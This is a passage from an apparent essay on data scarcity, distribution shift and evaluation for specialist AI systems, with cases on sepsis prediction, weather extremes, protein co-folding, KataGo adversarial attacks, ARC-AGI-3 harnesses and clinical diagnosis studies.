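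The estimate is the right order of magnitude. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 180,000 years to finish the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4. But Goldberg's comparison assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text. A robot that starts from a model trained on text and images may already be able to recognize a towel and interpret an instruction to fold it, and would then need recordings mainly to learn the movements.

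Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, goes through four ways to get more data:

1. People can operate robots by remote control and repeat a task over and over. The recordings are exact, but each hour of data takes an hour of skilled work.
2. Simulators work well for flying and walking, as the racing drone Swift showed. They are unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
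3. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. Researchers can't yet recover exact three-dimensional movements from it.
4. Robots that already do useful work can record what they do.

Goldberg favours the last option and co-founded a company that uses it, Ambi Robotics. Its sorting machines collected 22 years of recordings in four years while handling over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but the machines repeated the same basic task, at about seven seconds per package, so the recordings add more in quantity than in the range of tasks covered. Ambi used the data to help its machines learn a related skill, stacking.

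Collection has since sped up. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year, or about 11 years of continuous recording. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take almost 9,000 years, but if the yearly amount doubled every year, it would take about 13. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows, and a single company's total is weak evidence of that.

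### Work that leaves only a finished document

Professional work produces plenty of text, but most of it records only the end result. A law firm's archive contains the letter to the client, but usually not the searches that led nowhere, the argument a partner crossed out or the phone call that changed the advice. A model trained on such letters can learn what good advice looks like without learning how to arrive at it.

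Programming is an exception because programmers routinely save each change to their code, along with a description and often a test. These histories are very useful, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups to get their private code. Developers can also create new tasks automatically. In SWE-smith, a program introduces errors into working software, for instance by reversing a condition or deleting a loop, and keeps each error that makes at least one existing test fail. The model then has to repair the error.

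Other professions have no such history, so AI companies pay experts to create one. Some experts record demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, in an effort called Project Mercury. Other experts write tasks and the rubrics for grading them, usually on contracts of at least three months. Software companies then build practice environments, in which a model can attempt the tasks:

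1. Engineers put a program, such as an email client or a spreadsheet, in a sealed container. They may copy a real website or product.
2. They add a layer that turns the model's requests, such as clicking a button or typing a word, into actions and returns the result.
3. Each task comes with instructions, a starting state and a rule for deciding whether the attempt succeeded.
4. The environment logs every action, and developers reuse the logs to train later models.

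Several programs can be combined into a task closer to a real job. For example, a model might be writing code when a simulated colleague messages it to ask for a different feature.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments. An environment that copies a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies it spent several million dollars. The firms that supply experts are much larger. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of it, and Kourabi and Patel estimate that its rival Surge now has annual revenue of close to $1 billion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, well below the tens of billions they spend on computing.

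These budgets would cover expert-written tasks in many fields. If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes five hours to write and check one task with its rubric, ten thousand tasks would cost $5 million. The work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. Finding that many experts is easy in accounting but may be impossible in a specialty with 40 leading practitioners who all have other work.

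Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits how fast it can build them. The company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He said that trying to go much faster would produce "slop". The shortage especially affects systems meant to surpass the best practitioners, because less skilled people building the environments may not recognise an excellent answer.

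Forethought suggests recording ordinary work on a large scale. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. The researcher Tom Reed, quoted in Transformer, expects that the first such recordings would be unsuitable and that learning how to use them would take further rounds. McIntyre likewise thinks that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what kind of system would learn from the recordings. Forethought describes a future system that learns from as few examples as a person does, while McIntyre supplies data to the models that exist now. Raw recordings would improve those models' coverage, but someone would still need to divide the recordings into tasks and judge the results.

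### Why existing data stay closed

Copyright covers most textbooks, journal articles and legal commentaries, and whether training on them requires permission is still disputed in many countries. Developers avoid this dispute when the owner has granted a suitable licence. The code changes behind SWE-rebench all came from projects with permissive licences, and Levine and colleagues let anyone reuse OMol25 if they credit the source. Where a few publishers own a field's best material, developers depend on what those publishers will sell.

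Privacy law also limits the data available for training in medicine, law and finance, where the records concern clients who never agreed to that use. Removing names helps only partly, because a rare diagnosis, a date and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse, because a model trained on their records could pass any advantage those records give them to competitors. Forethought notes that AI suppliers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Makers of training data also restrict access to it. Most companies that build training environments sell them under exclusive contracts. Several AI companies stopped using Scale AI after its deal with Meta because their orders would have shown Meta which data they wanted most.

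Forethought expects contracts to overcome much of this. If a firm's records are worth $10 million to it but would add $100 million to the value of a model, the firm should be willing to sell them for $50 million. The sale can still fail if the firm holds out for more or wants to stay independent. Alternatively, the AI company could train a model that only that firm may use. This protects the firm's advantage, but the model would learn from only one company's cases instead of a whole industry's. Forethought thinks that once a firm adopted such a system, competition would force reluctant rivals to follow. That is plausible in finance or logistics, but less so for public hospitals and courts.

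Some of the most useful results are never published because they are failures. Wang and colleagues note that over 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical development. Suppose that exactly 10% succeed, and that researchers publish every success but only 30% of the failures. Successes then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27) = 27% of the published cases, and a model trained on them would greatly overestimate a candidate's chance of success. Published experiments also contradict one another, often because papers leave out conditions that affected the results. Kourabi and Patel describe two companies, Periodic Labs and Medra, that are building automated laboratories partly to avoid these problems, since companies that run their own experiments know all the inputs and keep the failed results. But a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can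 attempt a programming task 64 times for almost nothing.

### Public programmes

Governments own or fund much of the world's scientific data, so they can open it without persuading a competitor to share. The largest such effort is the American Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a platform to combine federal datasets with computing power and AI models.

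The department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Users will sign in once to reach models, simulation tools and datasets from the national laboratories. The department also announced 278 research awards, most to small teams, and the first year's total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of over $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, with industry's share in forms such as computing time and access to models.

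These figures measure activity and promises, but what matters for a new specialist system is how many datasets a researcher can now train on. Preparing datasets is slow because raw data from scientific instruments often lack the structure and descriptions that training requires, as AZoM's *American Science Cloud Accelerates Discovery Across Disciplines Using Advanced AI Techniques* explains. Funding is also uncertain. By late November, Congress had not passed the programme's budget for 2027, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said funding limits it. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

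Cell biology has the most concrete plan for getting the data it lacks. In April, Biohub (2026) committed $500 million over five years to measure cells and develop new instruments, and said the field needs "orders of magnitude more data". The total rose to $1.8 billion in October, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). The Department of Energy is contributing over $500 million through the Genesis Mission, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together contributing $300 million. The remaining $500 million or so appears to be the past cost of datasets that the National Institutes of Health will contribute, so the new investment is closer to $1.3 billion. Standardising the older data may still be good value, since the experiments are already done.

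In these fields, the time needed to fill a gap in the data depends mainly on whether each new example requires running a calculation, doing an experiment, waiting for a patient to recover or using a day of an expert's work.

| Field | What data exists | What could be made | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | hundreds of millions of measured cells, mostly from cell lines | experiments on more drugs, genes and living tissues | 100 million cells in a month, but only a small share of possible combinations |
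| Drugs bound to proteins | about 25,000 public structures, more inside companies | 500,000 structures under OpenBind's plan | planned for five years; 800 measurements in the first seven months |
| Computational chemistry | over 140 million calculations in OMol25 | further calculations, plus measurements to correct them | as fast as computing budgets allow; measurements are slower |
| Medicine | large numbers of records in separate, inconsistent systems | pooled records and new trials | pooling depends on law and agreements; trials take months to years |
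| Robotics | from one year to a few decades of recordings per collection | remote-controlled demonstrations and logs from working robots | about 11 years of recordings in a year at one company |
| Programming | public code with its history and tests | tasks made from past changes or deliberate errors | tens of thousands of tasks, mostly automatically |
| Other professional work | finished documents | demonstrations, rubrics, environments and screen recordings | 25 experts could write 10,000 tasks in a year, if the field has enough of them |

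## Performance outside the training data

A specialist system will meet cases that differ from those it was trained on, however large the training archive is. This difference is called distribution shift. It is a particular problem for a superhuman specialist, because people tend to consult the best practitioners about unusual cases.

Let P(x, y) be the distribution that produced the training data, where x is a case and y is the correct answer, and let Q(x, y) be the distribution in use. There is a distribution shift whenever Q differs from P. Developers usually set aside part of their archive for testing, which lets them estimate the average error over P:

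R_P = E_P[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ]

Users experience the average error over Q instead:

R_Q = E_Q[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ]

Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), a change in the joint distribution can come from the mix of cases, P(x), from what the same evidence implies, P(y | x), or both. For example, P(y | x) changes when criminals start to imitate a harmless pattern of payments.

Suppose a network diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones. In the clinic's archive, 90% of the photographs are sharp, so the test score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. Patients then start sending pictures from their phones, and half of those are blurred. Accuracy in use falls to 77.5%, although the network hasn't changed. Testing it on another 10,000 photographs from the archive would still give about 91.5%.

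### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression, a much simpler method than deep learning, but it also learned from past records and had the same problem.

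The usual measure for such models is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 stays like these, about 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag about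 23 of them, along with about 170 patients without it.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and it defined sepsis differently than Epic did. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to date the onset of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by reflecting that suspicion without helping the doctor.

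Tests of the Epic sepsis model at other hospitals gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. An alert would be most useful at these hospitals.

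Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American hospital systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share with the old version. This is a clear improvement, but Epic changed the method, the evidence and the local training together, so nobody can say how much the local training contributed. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a score of 30 would have raised an alarm in one system and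 not in another.

The mix of patients also affects a model's overall score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. About two thirds of patients went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with a severe infection. A hospital that used the model only on admitted patients would therefore get much worse performance than the overall score suggests. The same predictions also scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used.

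### Weather beyond the record

Record-breaking weather is a stricter test, because the training data for that place contain nothing as extreme. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues built such a test in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), published in final form as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same weather event.

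GraphCast and two other learned models were tested against HRES, the European physics-based forecast. Over all weather in 2020, most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, and its advantage was largest a few days ahead. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

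The averaging that blurs GraphCast's forecasts would produce some of this pattern even if the network modelled the weather perfectly. Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and the evidence implies a 20% chance of 42°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.2°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, this forecast is 4.8 degrees too low, even though the network's probabilities were correct. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes forecast the full 42°C. Looking only at record-breaking days also favours a model that forecasts too many records. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked for false alarms as well, and HRES still did better.

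In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) centred their reply on the mean forecast. They compared sets of forecasts from the European physics-based ensemble, the operational version of GenCast and a newer Google DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2. The table covers record heat over land in 2022.

| Measure | Physics-based ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
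|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble, three days ahead | – | 21% | 24% |

Weather services usually apply statistical corrections to raw physics-based forecasts before publishing them. After a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records, about as few as the learned models, and its Brier score improved by 14%. The learned models therefore still outperform the corrected ensemble, but by less than they outperform the raw one.

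The result also depends on which temperature dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in the weather centre's operational analysis and 622,799 in the ERA5 archive, but only 317,268 in both. The learned models clearly won when judged against the operational analysis, which they had been trained to match. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. Thermometers at 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent check. Against these, the learned models improved the Brier score for records by 7–10% three days ahead and by 16–19% three and a half days ahead. They still missed half of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the raw physics-based ensemble.

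Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to perform poorly as well, since they learn from the same history. That expectation now looks wrong for heat. One possible reason is that a local record may still fall within the range of the training data, because the network uses the same parameters everywhere. A temperature that London has never reached may be common in Madrid. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. But the reply covers only one variable and one year, so it doesn't settle the question for cold, wind or rain, or for temperatures that no place on Earth has recorded.

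### Altered proteins and untested genes

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether AlphaFold 3 and similar models respond to the forces that hold a drug-like molecule in a protein or recall what they have seen in similar proteins. They started with a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed every amino acid in contact with it in three ways:

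- They substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the attachments.
- They substituted phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
- They substituted amino acids with properties unlike the originals.

In the first version of the protein, all four models tested still put ATP in the same place, as if the attachments were there. In the second, some models shifted ATP, but two left it entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. This protein was in the training data, but three of the models gave much the same result on a second protein that wasn't.

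Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. It kept the same pose for more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. The confidence score, which works well on ordinary proteins, didn't reliably flag the problem. Among predictions scoring above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original pose in an altered pocket.

The expected answers come from chemical reasoning rather than measured structures, and some of the altered pockets might still hold the molecule weakly. The models also have to put the molecule somewhere, because they always output a complete structure. Some models did respond to some changes. As modifications to a sugar molecule made it progressively less able to bind, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. Still, a chemist who wants to know whether a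 mutation will stop a drug from working needs a model that responds to such changes.

High scores on ordinary tests don't rule out memorisation. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) gives AlphaFold 3 a success rate of 80.5% on a standard benchmark, but notes continuing concern that test cases overlap with the training data. However, a weakness in a test may matter less in practice. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025) cites earlier work in which AlphaFold 2's structures looked worse than measured ones when researchers checked them against known drug complexes, but gave about equally good results when used to search for new molecules.

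Models of the cell have a more basic difficulty. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with methods that fit on one line. Their first dataset recorded what happens when biologists boost one of 100 genes, or one of 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple rival just added the two separate effects:

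ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is a gene's activity in untreated cells on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its activity when biologists boost A or B alone. If the values are 5.0, 6.0 and 4.5, the predicted activity when both are boosted is 6.0 + 4.5 − 5.0 = 5.5. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

Only 5,035 of 124,000 measurements departed clearly from the sum, so adding may be hard to beat because genes seldom interact. But a biologist would want a complex model to find those departures, and none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For single genes absent from training, none consistently beat the average of the training data. The best method was a linear one that used gene-change experiments from a different type of cell. Training on millions of ordinary cells added little, which fits the idea that the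 obstacle is the coverage of the training data.

Other teams got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple method beat the best deep models. *Systema* found simple averages comparable to established methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) extends the pattern to a related task, predicting how one group of cells responds to a treatment from the responses of others. However, the 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that deep models do better on some newer measures and considers the matter open. A drug developer would have to choose the measure that fits the intended use, and until deep models outperform simple methods on that measure, the field doesn't have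 a mature method.

### An opponent who looks for the gap

In a contest, an opponent can search for new cases that cause trouble, whereas nobody selects them for that purpose in medicine or weather. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, learned through self-play, so its training contained mostly positions that competent players reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games.

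The attacking program was weak at Go, but it steered the game into unusual positions in which KataGo, a strong Go program, made serious blunders. In the best-known type of attack, KataGo misjudges the safety of a large ring-shaped group of its own stones. The attack also worked against other strong programs without further training of the attacker, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

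KataGo's developers trained it on such positions, but the weakness remained. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to recognise examples of the attack without learning the general principle, even though Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice.

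An ordinary opponent won't discover the ring by accident, so KataGo remains superhuman against people who don't know the trick. Systems that detect fraud or defend computer networks are less protected, because an attacker has a lasting reason to look for one reliable gap and can reuse it many times.

### Unfamiliar games

Developers can't include every case in training, but a system might work out an unfamiliar task while doing it. Forethought argues that trained networks generalise badly but learning methods generalise well, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go. A language model that can learn during a task would have some of the flexibility of these learning methods without retraining.

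ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with small turn-based games on a grid, which come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

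ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and features that OpenAI built for its own models summarise long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
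| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter made more difference than the reasoning effort, and an earlier experiment with another model suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost older moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

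The Standard harness is the right one for measuring progress between models because only it treats every company's model alike. On the non-public games, it gave Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes two different tests. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to customers who want a job done, since they can use whatever setup works best.

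Astra's notes suggest it learned the rules of the games. It recorded objects, controls and plans in its own shorthand. In a separate setup where it could write programs, it built a route finder for a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. This is hard to explain as recall of a stored answer, although developers may well have trained their models on similar games once the public examples were available.

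With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, and for each level it is the median among those who finished. The result is therefore little evidence of how Astra compares with the best human players. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and a wasted move does almost no harm. A doctor with an unfamiliar patient can't try ten treatments to see what each one does, and a lawyer may wait a year to learn whether an argument worked. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a general model can pick up an unfamiliar task quickly where it can experiment freely. It doesn't show how well the model would do in most specialist work, where experiments can be slow or dangerous.

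### Making systems less fragile

The most direct way to handle a shift is to add the missing cases to the training data. In weather, physics-based models can generate realistic extremes that have never occurred. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier learned model that forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included some. In biology, the useful additions are more gene-change experiments or confidential drug structures like those that improved OpenFold3. The Go experiments show the limit of this approach, since a program can learn every example of a weakness and still have that weakness.

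Another approach is to build known laws into the system. Engineers can add a penalty to the training error:

L = L_data + λ · V

where V measures how far an output breaks a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They can also let a network replace only part of a physics-based simulation, so that the equations still govern the rest. There is a trade-off, because AlphaFold 3 gained range by having fewer such rules than its predecessor, and Masters and colleagues now recommend putting more physics back in. Diagnosis and legal advice have few laws exact enough to use in this way.

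A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person when it is unsure. If p is the probability that its answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer and r the cost of a referral, it should answer only when

(1 − p) · C < r

If an error costs $10,000 and a referral costs $200, the system should answer only when its answer has a more than 98% chance of being correct. A radiology system that followed this rule might report on most scans and refer the difficult ones to a specialist, which would still be valuable.

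The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. A technique called conformal prediction gives a guarantee without trusting the network's own confidence:

1. The developer runs the network on n cases with known answers that it didn't train on, and records for each how implausible the network found the correct answer.
2. The developer sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 cases and α = 10%, that is the 90th.
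3. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose implausibility doesn't exceed the limit. The list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time.
4. If the list has a single entry, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it refers the case.

The 90% is an average over all cases, including those the system refers, so the answers it gives may be less reliable than that. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the n earlier ones, so it can fail when the distribution shifts, which is when people most need it.

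Engineers can look for a shift by training several networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on strange ones, so disagreement is a reason for the system to abstain. But networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the three learned weather models tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because they were trained on the same archive. At present, abstention is most dependable for difficult cases of a kind seen in training and least dependable for cases unlike anything in training.

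Developers can also update a system after release, as hospitals do when they train Epic's model on their own patients. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters for this, and Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in performance during a study period of almost six months the following year. A small hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need 25 years to collect as many. Updating can also introduce errors. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, and a model trained on that record may give similar patients lower scores.

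### Learning after release

Continual learning means that a system learns from new cases without being retrained from scratch. People do this throughout their careers, but in neural networks, new training can erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, as an example with a single parameter θ shows. Suppose the network's error is (θ − 1)² on the old task and (θ − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets θ to 1. If the developer then trains only on the new task, θ moves to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. Training does not correct this increase because it now measures only the error on the new task. Training on both tasks together gives θ = 2 and an error of 1 on each. Adding a second parameter that only the new task uses could bring both errors to zero.

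The usual remedies follow from this example. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which is the same as training on both tasks. They can give the new task some parameters of its own and freeze the rest. Or they can penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most before:

L = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to the old tasks. Each remedy has a drawback. Mixing requires the old data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. The number of separate parameters grows with the number of tasks, and a strong penalty makes new skills harder to learn. Mixing preserved the small DeepSeek model's programming gains, so it can work well if the developer has both sets of data.

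In 2026, the systems in this section still learn in separate rounds. Mass General Brigham kept its sepsis model unchanged throughout the study, and weather centres fine-tune a model on recent years before putting it into service. Language models get around this limit by storing what they learn as text. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex keep their earlier reasoning and summarise long conversations, as the Provider Adapter does. Storing text doesn't change the parameters, so it can't cause forgetting in the network, but a summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

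Notes were enough for games that a person can learn in minutes, but notes and long prompts are less promising substitutes for years of professional training. Forethought expects AI systems to remain weaker than people at learning from few examples and applying what they learn to new situations, even when the systems first match human researchers overall. The possible remedies it lists include longer and more flexible learning from context. Engineers already routinely update specialist systems in rounds, mixing in old data, but a system that improves with every case it handles, as a good surgeon does, would need methods that are not yet routine.

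## From test results to dependable service

A hospital considering a diagnostic system needs to know whether its patients will do better with the system than without it, which a test score only partly shows. Medicine has long tested new treatments in stages, and much the same stages apply to software. A system can answer exam questions, then work through the records of past patients, then take part in a randomised trial, and finally go into routine use. Each stage tends to take longer and cost more than the one before, and can reveal problems that earlier stages couldn't. The first two stages mostly count as laboratory work on the readiness scale, even if the system scores highly.

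### Exam questions and past patients

Much of the evidence comes from the easiest stage of testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions and only 5% of which used real patient data. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) adds that very few of the studies measured whether a model could detect uncertainty in its own answers.

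A medical exam question gives the relevant findings, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and has an answer key. It can hardly test whether a doctor would have forgotten something, because the right answer is printed on the page. Stanford HAI reports that on NOHARM, a benchmark of open-ended cases, leading language models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About three quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

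Past patient records make a harder test because nobody has tidied them up for teaching. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's model o1 and two senior physicians in internal medicine on the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses based on what the record contained at each of three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor saw the patient, and when the hospital admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

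| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked well, as one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The model led the better physician by nine patients at the first assessment and by two at admission, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

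That is fair for written records, but they held only what nurses and doctors had chosen to ask, measure and write down, so people had already done part of the diagnostic work. The model couldn't see how ill a patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, rather than name the disease. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, so whether an answer is "very close to the true diagnosis" is a matter of judgement.

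The rest of the study used written cases and an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On a set of teaching cases, it did not outperform physicians by a statistically significant margin at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the version in Science dropped the word "superhuman". Dropping it was right by the standard of a superhuman specialist, since two physicians can't represent the best diagnosticians, let alone a team of them.

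A model that is accurate by itself may also fail to help the doctor who uses it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with AI and found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance. The trial was small and used written cases and a model from 2023, and doctors may have become better at using such tools since. But a hospital that bought GPT-4 for its doctors because the model scored 92% would have got results closer to 76%.

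### A randomised trial of mammography

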